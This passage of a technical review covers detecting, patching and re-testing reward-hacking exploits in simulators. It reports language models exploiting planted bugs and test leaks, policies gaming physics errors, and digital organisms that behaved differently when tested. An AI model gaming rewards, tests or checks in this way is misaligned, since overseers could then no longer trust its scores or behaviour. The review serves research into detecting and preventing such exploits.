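A fixed detector invites exploits that stay just below its thresholds. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train the detector against an opponent that tries to evade it. They work with language models, where a learned reward model scores each answer. One model, the Hacker, receives

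R + λ log A,

where R is the score and A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. At A = 1 the Hacker loses nothing, and at A = 0.01 it loses 4.6λ. (The full objective also keeps the Hacker close to ordinary language.) The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest answers and on old ones that had fooled it, so that it doesn't forget earlier tricks. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it in the training of another model, where it lowers the reward for suspicious answers.

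For Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the share of programming answers that gamed the tests rose from 3.8 per cent before reinforcement learning to 56.9 per cent after it. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers limited the share to 32.3 per cent. The Auditor limited it to 18.4 per cent, which prevented most of the increase but was still almost five times the rate before training. The Auditor has not been shown to work on physics. A robotics team that tried it would have an advantage because it could label the attacker's rollouts by running the policy in a reference simulation.

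Dann and colleagues set a policy against a learned simulator instead. At each step, the attacking policy's reward is the distance between the simulator's prediction and what the true environment does next. If V* is the most that any policy can collect in this way, then for every policy

|J − Ĵ| ≤ γLV*,

where J and Ĵ are its true and simulated returns, γ is the factor by which later rewards count less, and L limits how sharply the expected return can change with the state. If even the best attacker collects little, no policy can gain much from the simulator's errors. The reverse doesn't hold, because a large prediction error may have no effect on the reward.

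The simulator is then trained on the states the attacker found. In five control tasks, this made its errors in difficult regions, such as contacts and joint limits, 1.55 to 2.2 times smaller than those of a simulator trained on ordinary data. In one task, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate in easy states. In a separate experiment, policies trained only in the improved simulators came close to the best possible return on four tasks, while an ordinary learned simulator produced poor policies on three of them. The "true environment" in these tests was a conventional simulation. A hand-written simulator has no true environment to compare with, but its developer could reward an attacker for finding states where the result of one normal time step differs from the result of computing the same interval in many shorter steps. This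 would reveal integration errors but not errors in the simulator's equations.

Competition can also encourage cheating. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adversary changed the resistance of a robot's joints and earned reward when one of two agents outperformed the other. The adversary seemed to recognize the agents and made the task harder for only one of them. A tester rewarded for the gap between its returns in two simulators could cheat similarly, by recognizing the reference simulator and standing still there.

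### Planting bugs to test the tester

A tester that reports no faults may be bad at finding them. To check, the developer can plant known bugs in a copy of the simulator and count how many the tester finds. Software engineers use the same method, called mutation testing, when they make small edits to a program to assess its tests. Old bugs work well because they are realistic. For example, a team using PhysX could restore the constant that caused the false contacts in the basket.

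The count also gives a rough estimate of how many real bugs remain. Suppose a tester finds 16 of 20 planted bugs and 8 that nobody planted. If it also finds 80 per cent of real bugs, there were about 10 real bugs and about 2 remain. This estimate is too low if the planted bugs are easier to find, which is likely when the same person planted them and wrote the tester.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael reduced this risk by fixing their list of fifteen faults in advance. Their method found all fifteen in clean data, but only 12 after they added a little measurement noise. Three general methods for comparing data found 10 to 12 in clean data, and each also raised a false alarm on one of the two healthy simulators. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a tester with an 82 per cent chance of finding each fault has a 5 per cent chance of finding all fifteen. Planting each fault in several sizes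 also helps, since a test that detects a mass error of 30 per cent may miss one of 1 per cent.

Testers who plant a bug also have to establish whether an agent used it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) automates this for text games. The games contain planted flaws, such as a hidden file with the solution or a logical bug in the code, and software records every time a language model uses one, so no person or second model has to judge the behaviour. In a physics simulator, the faulty line of code could write to a log each time it changes a force.

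On average, the twelve language models that Roth and colleagues tested exploited the planted logical bugs in 34.8 per cent of runs. The rates ranged from 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50 per cent for Qwen3.6-plus, but each model had only about 25 runs. The models were trying to win, so these rates understate what they could find if asked to look for bugs. Most models also exploited bugs more often in harder games, so planted bugs may reveal little in a task that the agent can already do well without them.

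The most direct comparison is to train an ordinary policy and run the tester on separate copies of the same faulty simulator, with the same amount of computing time. If the policy exploits five planted bugs and the tester finds only three of them, the tester isn't ready to replace the other checks.

### What a clean result does not prove

If tests on 10,000 randomly sampled states find no fault, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of states sampled that way trigger one. A training run of 200 million steps could still contain up to 60,000 faulty steps. The figure also applies only to states sampled in the same way as the tests, whereas training steers the learner towards states that yield high reward. Xiao and colleagues state that their tests cannot guarantee a correct engine.

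Agreement between versions is even weaker evidence that a simulator is free of bugs. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven reinforcement-learning environments and found no change in the physics, but this comparison would miss a bug present in every release.

If a trained tester finds no exploits, the simulator may still contain some that a tester with a different reward or a larger computing budget could find. The same is true when hack agents are run until they find nothing. The result also no longer holds once the developer changes the robot, the reward or the engine, because the learner may then be able to reach a fault it couldn't reach before, or gain reward from one that was previously worthless.

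## Where should the patch go once an exploit is found?

A developer can usually stop an exploit in several places. Players of NERO put walls around their evolving robots to teach them to steer around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. The game's makers could have fixed the bug in the Torque engine, forbidden the wiggle, subtracted points for leaving the floor, or removed every robot that climbed. Any of these changes would have stopped the climbing, but only fixing the engine would have removed its cause. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots walked around the walls after the team closed the loophole, but they don't say which of these changes the team made.

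If a patch leaves the cause of an exploit in place, the next policy can still find it, but a patch that changes too much of the simulator can break physics that was correct. The developer therefore needs to know what went wrong before choosing where to patch.

### From a strange rollout to its cause

The repair starts with replaying the rollout exactly, as Zhou and colleagues did. This requires a record of the motor commands, which takes up little space. A 20-second rollout with 4 ms steps and 12 motors contains 60,000 commands, or about half a megabyte at eight bytes each. The record should also include the exact engine version and everything the training code randomized. Even with this record, simulators that run on graphics processors may fail to repeat a rollout. In that case, the developer can run the policy a few hundred times and use the exploit's frequency instead of an exact replay.

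The developer next looks for the first impossible event, because what looks odd on video is often a late consequence. A viewer notices the can in flight, but the fault was the overlap that PhysX reported while the can was hardly moving. The developer therefore runs every check on every physics step and starts from the earliest alarm. With a slow energy leak, even the earliest alarm comes late, but the last step at which the alarm's running sum S was zero marks roughly where the leak began. For the leak of 0.09 J per step, that is 25 steps before the alarm.

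If no alarm goes off, the developer can use binary search to find the step where the exploit occurred. They replay the rollout to its midpoint, then switch to a reference simulation and let the policy continue. If the suspicious reward still arrives, the event that produced it came before the midpoint; otherwise, it came after. Thirteen rounds narrow 5,000 steps to one, although each round may need several runs where contacts make the outcome vary. The search works for a single event, such as a launch, but not for a vibration that continually gains a little energy.

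The developer then changes one setting shortly before the event and watches what happens. Zhou and colleagues did this for 21 failed rollouts in which the can had flown out of its basket:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed at most 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 m/s |

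Extra solver iterations raised the success rate somewhat, but they did not fix the exploit, because the can still shot out at 11 m/s. Almost any change alters how a can bounces, and some cans probably landed in the basket by chance. The developer should therefore measure the impossible quantity, here the can's speed, as well as the reward.

A setting can suppress the event without being its cause. Limiting the separation speed made the push gentler, but the engine still pushed apart objects that were not touching. Zhou and colleagues found the faulty constant only by tracing the contact calculation.

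### Six layers

The candidates for a patch form layers, from the engine at the bottom to the rules of the task at the top.

| Layer | Effect on the cause | What else changes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Removes it for every task | Any motion that uses the corrected code | Often the same; a more exact integrator may need several force calculations per step |
| Simulator settings | Usually weakens it | Sound motion in the whole scene | Doubles if the time step is halved |
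| Environment | Removes it if the fault lies in the scene; otherwise blocks the way to it | The places and starting states that the policy meets | Almost the same |
| Action space | Removes it if the command itself is unphysical; otherwise forbids the trigger | Legitimate uses of the same command | Almost the same |
| Reward | Leaves it in place but makes it less profitable | The balance between the policy's other goals | Almost the same |
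| Termination condition | Leaves it in place but cuts off later reward | States from which the policy could learn to recover | Often lower, because rollouts end sooner |

The false contacts in PhysX allow a direct comparison of patches at the two lowest layers. Correcting the constant removed all artifacts from LingBot-VA's rollouts on the container tasks. When Zhou and colleagues instead changed the contact offset setting (the distance at which PhysX begins to compute contacts) to 1 mm, the number of rollouts with an artifact only halved. In a larger test with the model HyVLA, the corrected constant still left an artifact in 1 of 300 rollouts, down from 40.

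Repairing the engine can be difficult because some engines don't come with source code, and a team that corrects its own copy has to reapply the correction to every later release until the engine's makers adopt it. Settings are easier to change, but they affect everything in the scene, which is how the permanent speed limit harmed a sound task. A shorter time step also adds computing time to every future run. If halving the step doubles the length of a 10-hour training run, 20 more runs take an extra 200 hours.

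Sometimes the fault lies in the starting positions rather than the engine. In the benchmark LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states put objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 mm deep. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s before the robot had touched anything. The engine was responding to real overlaps, so the remedy is to correct the starting positions. The fault hardly affected the scores, because the objects had come to rest before the policy acted. A policy in training that could act from the first step might learn to exploit the push.

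Patches to the reward and the termination condition are the quickest to write and the easiest to undo by accident. A penalty stops working when someone lowers its weight, and relaxing a termination condition can bring back the behaviour it had hidden, as happened with the hip-sliding humanoid. These patches make sense as a stopgap while someone repairs the cause, or when the simulator is right and the task was badly specified.

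### The soft robots that drew energy from the ground

Cheney and colleagues had to deal with a fault that involved several layers. Their soft robots evolved to have few cells, because the simulator gave small bodies longer time steps, and then drew energy from sinking into the ground.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the team ended the exploit by raising the minimum size of a robot, adjusting the time-step formula so that cells sank less, and increasing the damping on contact with the ground. Each change acts on a different step of the exploit. The minimum size excludes the bodies that got the longest time steps. The new formula limits how deep a cell can sink. A cell moving down at 1 m/s can sink 1 cm in a 10 ms step, but only 1 mm in a 1 ms step. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the shorter step cuts that energy to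 a hundredth. The damping absorbs some of the remaining energy.

The time-step formula was the root cause. A short, fixed step would have been the most direct fix, but it would have used more computing time, which the formula was meant to save. The other two changes have side effects. The minimum size rules out small robots that move by valid means, and the damping takes energy from any robot that hops or bounces. Because the team made all three changes together, the outcome doesn't show which were necessary. Three more evolutionary runs, each with one change reversed, could have shown that.

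### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) patched one exploit in their hide-and-seek experiments, penalized another in only one version of the game, and kept a third. They trained two teams in a MuJoCo arena with boxes and ramps that agents could grab and lock in place. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets any points. On each later step, hiders get 1 point if all of them are hidden from the seekers and lose 1 point otherwise, while seekers get the opposite.

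The first arenas had no boundary, so hiders used their head start to pick up something to hide behind and ran away with it until the game ended. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers stopped this by adding walls and a penalty, and suppose the penalty was a backup. OpenAI's captions, which Packt Hub repeats, mention only the penalty and describe endless running as rare. Baker and colleagues set the penalty at 10 points for an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square.

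A 10-point penalty is large enough only if it applies at every step. Hiders gain 2 points per step by hiding instead of standing in view, so losing 10 points per step easily outweighs that gain. A one-time penalty of 10 points would be too small, because escaping for 144 steps can gain them up to 288 points. The walls seem to have mattered too. In two variants without walls and with one agent per team, the hiders again learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields. If the penalty applied there, it may have kept them near the arena, but it didn't stop them from using this tactic.

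In a hide-and-seek game, seekers learned to climb into the hiders' shelters with ramps, and hiders learned to remove the ramps by forcing them through the corner of the arena. A contact error causes this, so the direct remedies are a shorter time step, stiffer contacts or thicker walls. In a simpler version of the game with one fixed room, both teams lose points for taking an object outside. This discourages the exploit, but ramps can still pass through the wall. Baker and colleagues list no such penalty for the main game. Hiders' usual defence there became dragging the ramps to the edge and locking them, which is legitimate. Packt Hub describes another contact exploit, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards, but mentions no repair for it.

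**Box surfing.** After 380 million games, seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Agents can apply a force to themselves even when they are off the ground, so an agent that holds the box it is standing on moves the box with it. In reality, when a person standing on a box pushes themselves forwards with their feet, they push the box backwards with equal force, so they can't move themselves and the box forwards together.

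MuJoCo computed the effect of this force correctly. The fault was in the action space, which gave agents a force without a counterforce. Allowing the force only when an agent is on the floor would patch the exploit, but it would also stop agents from walking on locked boxes. A more exact patch would apply the opposite force to whatever the agent stands on. The floor or a locked box would stay put, while a loose box would slide backwards.

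Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the published game, where it is the fifth of six stages of strategy. They wanted to see what competition between agents would produce, and they had not foreseen surfing. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was "exciting when it did" happen (*Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*). But their paper also lists surfing among the inaccuracies that agents exploited, and calls for methods of building environments without such behaviour. A team training robots for a real room would have no reason to keep it, because no real robot could ride a box this way.

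The hiders eventually learned to defend themselves by locking every box before building their shelter, but this was a poor substitute for a patch. By Quanta's count, the defence appeared after 458 million games, about 70 million games after surfing did. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even then, probably because teams of one or two often didn't have time to lock all the boxes.

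### Testing the patch

A patch has to remove the exploit's reward without changing the reward for sound behaviour. The developer first tests the patch by replaying the stored rollout and switching the patch on just before the impossible event. They then run the exploiting policy itself from many starting states, because a recorded sequence of commands shows only one version of the exploit.

For the second test, they run trusted controllers on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues checked the PhysX repair this way on 39 other tasks, and LingBot-VA's success rate hardly moved. If the rollouts were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the repair is unlikely to have changed the overall rate by more than 3 points. With only 20 rollouts per task, a fall from 18 successes to 10 on a single task, like the one that the permanent speed limit caused, would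 stand out, but a fall from 19 to 17 would not.

The stored rollout then becomes a regression test, which developers rerun after every later change to check that the fault hasn't returned. Faults return easily, for example when someone updates the engine and loses a local correction, or lengthens the time step to save money. The test should check a physical limit, such as an energy residual below 0.1 J, rather than the exact path, because even a harmless change to the engine can send bodies along a different path after a few contacts.

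Small tests are the most useful because they run quickly and show which code is faulty. Zhou and colleagues' check of the contact code by itself, with 20 false contacts and four real ones, would work well as a small test. It needs the real contacts because an engine that ignored all contacts would otherwise pass.

It is also worth saving the exploiting policy and rerunning it before each large training run. Less reliable exploits need more rollouts to detect. The Q\*bert agent's exploit worked in only 8 of 30 test rollouts, so a ten-rollout test would miss it about one time in 20.

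### What to do with the trained policy

After a patch, the developer still has a policy that learned from the faulty simulator. They can discard it and restart, go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), or continue training it.

Continuing saves the most time, and in very large projects it may be the only practical choice. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run for language-model agents during which the developers merged 305 fixes into 114 collections of environment code, too many to restart training after each one. They had audited the environments beforehand, but the rollouts exposed many more faults. For example, one programming environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained the correct solution in its version history.

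The best evidence on the drawbacks of continuing a training run instead of restarting it comes from OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Its training lasted ten months, while the game, the reward and the network kept changing. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes more than twenty operations, called surgery, that let training continue from the existing network after such changes. One game update came eight days before the championship match, too late to restart training.

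Afterwards, they trained a second agent from scratch in the final environment. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the old agent, whose skill had levelled off. They estimated that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have stretched the project to 40 months. These figures are a reason to continue training the same agent while patches come every week or two, then restart a single time after the environment has settled. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of restarting, because the second agent also had the final network design and avoided the first run's failed experiments. Also, most of the changes were new features and game updates, not repairs of exploits.

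A policy trained before a patch may learn poorly afterward because it has stopped exploring alternatives. Many robot policies choose each command at random around a preferred value, with a spread σ that often shrinks during training. Suppose the exploit uses a preferred value of 0 and proper walking needs a command of at least 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the policy samples a command that high 16 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.1, it does so about once in 3.5 million attempts. Raising σ again after the patch is an easy remedy, though it makes the robot's motion clumsier for a while.

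The network itself may also have become worse at learning, an effect called loss of plasticity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term when an agent trained on one set of data and then another ends up worse than an agent trained only on the second. The paper also found that some remedies from other kinds of learning fail for algorithms that learn only from their latest rollouts, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is standard for robots. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) studies how σ affects plasticity loss in PPO, so the two problems may be related.

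*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) tested PPO on a simulated four-legged robot while the floor's friction kept changing. The robot did well at first, but its performance fell dramatically as the changes continued. Variants that keep the network's parameters small, or that are designed for continual learning, maintained their performance much better. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a severe loss in an agent that switched repeatedly between Atari games, compared with an agent that started afresh after every switch. Both experiments involved many changes and no exploits, so they make poor recovery plausible after a long series of patches but don't show that a policy shaped by one exploit recovers worse than any other.

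Going back to a checkpoint from before the exploit keeps early skills, such as balance, without the habit of exploiting the bug. To find that checkpoint, the developer runs a few hundred rollouts of each saved checkpoint in the unpatched simulator and looks for the exploit. It is sensible to go back one checkpoint further, because the motion that leads to an exploit can appear before the exploit does, as when the half-cheetah's stumbling developed into a cartwheel.

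Anyone who keeps an old policy should also clear the stored rollouts and observation ranges from earlier training. Some algorithms reuse stored rollouts, so they would keep training the policy on the false physics after the patch. Many programs also scale observations by their past range. If an exploit produced speeds of 20 m/s, a normal walking speed of 1 m/s may now be scaled to almost the same value as standing still.

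A restart avoids all of this and tests whether a policy can learn the task from scratch in the patched environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran this test for repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. Policies trained from scratch came close to the best possible result in all three. But in the blood-sugar task, the policy got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. A patch that works in a short run may fail in a longer one, so the fresh run should be at least as long as the runs the developer plans to rely on.

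For a walking robot that trains in a few hours, restarting training is the obvious choice. When training takes weeks, it makes sense to continue from a clean checkpoint during development and restart only for the final policy.

### A new version number

A patch changes the task, so the environment needs a new version number even after a one-line fix. Suppose a published policy scored 1,400 points with the help of a false contact, and the best sound policy scores 1,000 after the patch. If both results carry the same environment name, the later policy looks worse. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the widely used library, says that differences between implementations make it hard for researchers to compare results and build on each other's work.

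Gymnasium puts a version number in the name of each task, as in Humanoid-v5. Its MuJoCo tasks began as version 0 in 2016, and version 1 followed soon after to correct configuration errors, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. Small faults also lead to new versions. In April 2026, the taxi-driving game Taxi moved to version 4 because its rain option had not worked as documented, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026).

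The record should also include the engine's version, because the missing contact forces in Ant and Humanoid first appeared when old tasks were run on a newer version of MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics tasks describe how the developers pinned MuJoCo to version 2.3.3 until they could resolve a problem. In the same release, they reverted their changes to a kitchen task because the changes had caused confusion about its action space and the task no longer matched the original, on which existing datasets were based.

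Running an old policy in the patched version is better than comparing published scores, but it isn't a fair test of the method that produced the policy. Berner and colleagues rated all stages of OpenAI Five in the final version of the game, and note that this put earlier agents at a disadvantage because they had trained under older rules. A fair comparison of two methods requires training both in the patched version. The old version should remain available so that others can reproduce the earlier results and test their detectors on the known fault.

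## Does repeated patching use up the exploits or lead to subtler ones?

The soft robots and the hide-and-seek agents each required several patches. Whether patching eventually uses up the exploits depends on which learner is searching and for how long. A modest claim is that, for a given training algorithm, task and amount of computing time, further runs will find no exploit worth having after a finite number of patches. A much stronger claim is that a finite number of patches leaves nothing for any learner to find, however long it searches. Developers can check the modest claim by training again, but they can easily mistake a run without exploits for evidence of the stronger claim too.

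### Why a simulator can look clean

Suppose a simulator contains 110 exploits. Ten are easy, and a training run comes across each of them once on average. The other 100 are rare, and a run comes across each of them 0.001 times on average, or once in a thousand runs. The developer patches everything that a run finds, and the patches create no new faults. If discoveries happen independently, an exploit with rate λ per run survives n runs with probability

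e^(−λn).

The table gives the expected numbers. The last column shows how many a learner with a hundred times as much search, and so a hundred times the rate, would find in a single run at that point.

| Runs so far | Easy exploits left | Rare exploits left | Chance that the next run finds nothing | Finds by the stronger learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 99.9 | 6% | 13.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 99.7 | 66% | 10.0 |
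| 5 | 0.07 | 99.5 | 87% | 9.5 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 99.0 | 91% | 9.4 |

After five runs the developer has written about ten patches, and the sixth run will probably find nothing. The simulator looks clean, but nine tenths of its exploits remain. The stronger learner would find about nine of the rare ones in one run. Five more runs with the original learner would hardly change that number, because it has no easy exploits left to find. Bringing the expected number of rare exploits below one would take about 4,600 runs with the original learner, or about 46 with the stronger one.

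The rates are invented, and real training differs from the model in ways that mostly slow patching. A run tends to settle on the exploit that earns the most, which hides the others, so even the easy ones may be found one at a time. Patches can also create new exploits. If each patch creates q on average, clearing an initial ten exploits takes an average of 10/(1 − q) patches. That is 12.5 patches for q = 0.2 and 20 for q = 0.5, and at q = 1 the expected number is infinite.

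A developer can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate how many new exploits the same learner would find in another training run. The developer trains the learner several times on the same unpatched simulator, with different random seeds, and lists the exploits found in each run. The estimate is the number of exploits that appeared in exactly one run, divided by the number of runs. The estimate doesn't apply to a stronger learner, which finds exploits at different rates.

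### The exploits that nobody detects

The model also assumes that the developer recognizes every exploit that a run finds. Suppose the checks detect only eight of the ten easy ones. The other two use a floor with too much grip, which leaves the energy in balance. After five rounds of patching, the eight are almost certainly gone, but the other two still appear in run after run. The checks missed a fifth of the easy exploits at the start and now miss about 97 per cent of those that remain. The number of alarms has fallen to almost zero, just as it would have if the checks had caught everything.

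The developer causes this selection effect by patching only the exploits that the checks reveal. The remaining exploits can therefore become subtler on average, even though no single exploit has changed and the policy is no more capable. The effect doesn't require the policy to train against the detector, which happens when a penalty rewards behaviour just under a threshold. Training may then add to the effect, because a policy that has lost its eight highest-reward exploits is more likely to use the other two.

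Comparing the results of two different kinds of check gives a rough estimate of how many exploits both missed. Suppose an energy check finds eight exploits and people watching video find five, with four found by both. The reviewers caught half of the energy check's eight. If they also caught half of all exploits, there are about ten in total. The two checks found nine between them, so about one is missing. The estimate is too low if both checks tend to miss the same exploits, such as those that rely on a floor with slightly too much grip.

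### The nearest unblocked strategy

A separate argument against convergence is that an optimizer whose top-ranked option is forbidden may switch to a similar one that is still allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, called this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that judges X to be the best thing to do, and whose designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything in X. The next-best option may then be X′, the thing most similar to X that does not trigger P. This can happen even in a simple system. If a weak chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board and its programmer forbids that, it may start moving the queen to the left edge for the same bad reason.

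For a simulated robot the argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a contact error launches the robot forwards when its foot strikes the floor at about 35 degrees, and that the return for striking at angle a is

1,000 − 5(a − 35)².

A gait that doesn't exploit the contact error earns a reward of 400. The developer forbids angles from 32 to 38 degrees, where the recorded launches occurred, but the robot moves to just over 38 degrees and still earns about 955. The ban has to cover 24 to 46 degrees before the first gait earns more, and a ban that wide may rule out the angles that ordinary walking needs. Correcting the contact error removes the launch at every angle.

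The argument therefore assumes that similar behaviours earn similar rewards, and that the patch blocks the observed behaviour without fixing its cause. Vibrations that gain energy from the integrator satisfy the first assumption, because a slightly slower vibration gains slightly less energy. If an exploit works only when two corners collide at one exact angle, no similar behaviour earns the reward, so forbidding that collision may be enough. The second assumption holds for many patches to the action space, the reward and the termination conditions, but not for a correct repair of the engine.

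The result also depends on how training proceeds after a patch. If it continues from the exploiting policy, that policy will first try small variations of the exploit. Restarting from scratch removes this head start, but the new policy may also find a variation that still earns reward.

A reply, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, accepts the problem and looks for a way to learn semi-general patches that cover more than the observed behaviour. For physics errors, the equations that the simulator was supposed to solve often already provide the general patch.

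### What the theorems rule out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize an imperfect reward. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, raising one return can never lower the other.

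Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, but it becomes hackable if the robot may clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, scores 0.5 under both this reward and the true one. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under this reward and 1 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these behaviors in opposite order.

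The theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that includes an open set, which means that from some policy one can change the action probabilities slightly in any direction. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on a return being a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. If neither condition holds, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, since those also contain an open set. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable reward always exists.

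The theorem compares two rewards in one world, whereas a physics error involves one reward in two worlds. The proof does not carry over because the return is not linear in the quantities that describe the physics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) handles this case by comparing two gradients at each policy, the direction of change that most increases the simulated return and the one that most increases the true return. If these directions differ at some policy, a small change there raises the simulated return and lowers the true one. If they agree everywhere, policies rank the same in the simulator as in reality. Any simulator error that affects the ranking is therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. The paper also adds a missing condition to the theorem on finite lists of policies, and shows that even the corrected conditions do not guarantee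 an unexploitable pair of worlds.

This is weaker evidence against the strong claim than it seems, because both theorems prove only that a misranked pair exists, not that training would find it or that the difference is large enough to matter. A simulator that ranks a policy worth 1,000.001 points above one worth 1,000.002 is exploitable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Both papers also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

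*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore goes on to ask when no pair can be misranked by more than ε points in both worlds. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let later rewards count less by a factor γ per step. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two worlds give to what happens next. A sufficient condition is

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

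With γ = 0.9, the largest possible misranking is on the order of 100δ. With γ = 0.99, which makes the learner look about 100 steps ahead, it rises to 10,000δ. δ must then be about 0.0001 to keep every misranking below 1 point out of a possible 100.

Physics simulators do badly on this measure. Most are deterministic, so if the simulator places a foot even a micrometre off, the two worlds share no outcomes and δ is 1. The paper's exact formula then allows misrankings of up to 99 points out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Because δ is a maximum, fixing 99 of 100 faults can leave it unchanged. The bound is better suited to learned simulators that predict probabilities than to physics engines with a list of bugs.

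Patching can aim for less than removing every exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a trusted reference policy. The best policy by definition scores at least as high as the reference under the repaired reward, and a separate theorem shows that it is also at least as good under the true reward. The result concerns rewards, not physics, but a robotics team could reasonably ask for a similar guarantee that the policy it is about to use is no worse in reality than the one it already trusts. Such a guarantee would not cover other policies or the exploits they might use.

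### Creatures that reformed and organisms that did not

Repeated patching has eliminated exploits in some recorded cases and led to subtler ones in others. Sims's swimmers and jumpers moved as intended after two repairs, and the robots in NERO walked around walls once the developers had closed the loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar outcome for GenProg, the evolutionary program-repair system behind the deleted answer files. When GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, so it made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When another project limited the processor time programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In every case, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

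One patch was enough in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who wanted neural networks to learn which objects were edible. The experiment alternated food and poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. They just ate whatever followed poison and nothing that followed food. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

These successes support the modest claim, but they involved small learners by current standards, and nobody later ran a much larger search for remaining exploits. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the share in which patching worked is weak evidence of how often it works in general.

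William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. After the physicists patched the model, the next search again found excellent scores by violating another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Two rounds can't show that the failures would have continued, but they do show how little the model's testing had covered. The testing presumably dealt with arrangements that a physicist would consider, and the search soon produced ones that no physicist would.

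Charles Ofria's digital organisms got past more fixes. These are small computer programs that copy themselves, with mutations, and compete for space. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster and so copy themselves faster. To study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop their copying speed from improving. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

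Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they recognized those inputs, so they looked harmless. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. That helped, but speeds still rose, because organisms had evolved to perform the profitable tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p. If its later advantage is proportional to p, its expected advantage is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half, the example Lehman and colleagues give.

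Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors. The earlier fixes had changed the test but kept it separate from the environment where organisms benefited from copying faster. The last fix measured speed in that environment, so behaving differently during a test no longer helped. A robotics team that selects policies by their scores in one fixed set of test scenes runs the same risk as Ofria did with his fixed inputs.

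### Do stronger learners exploit more?

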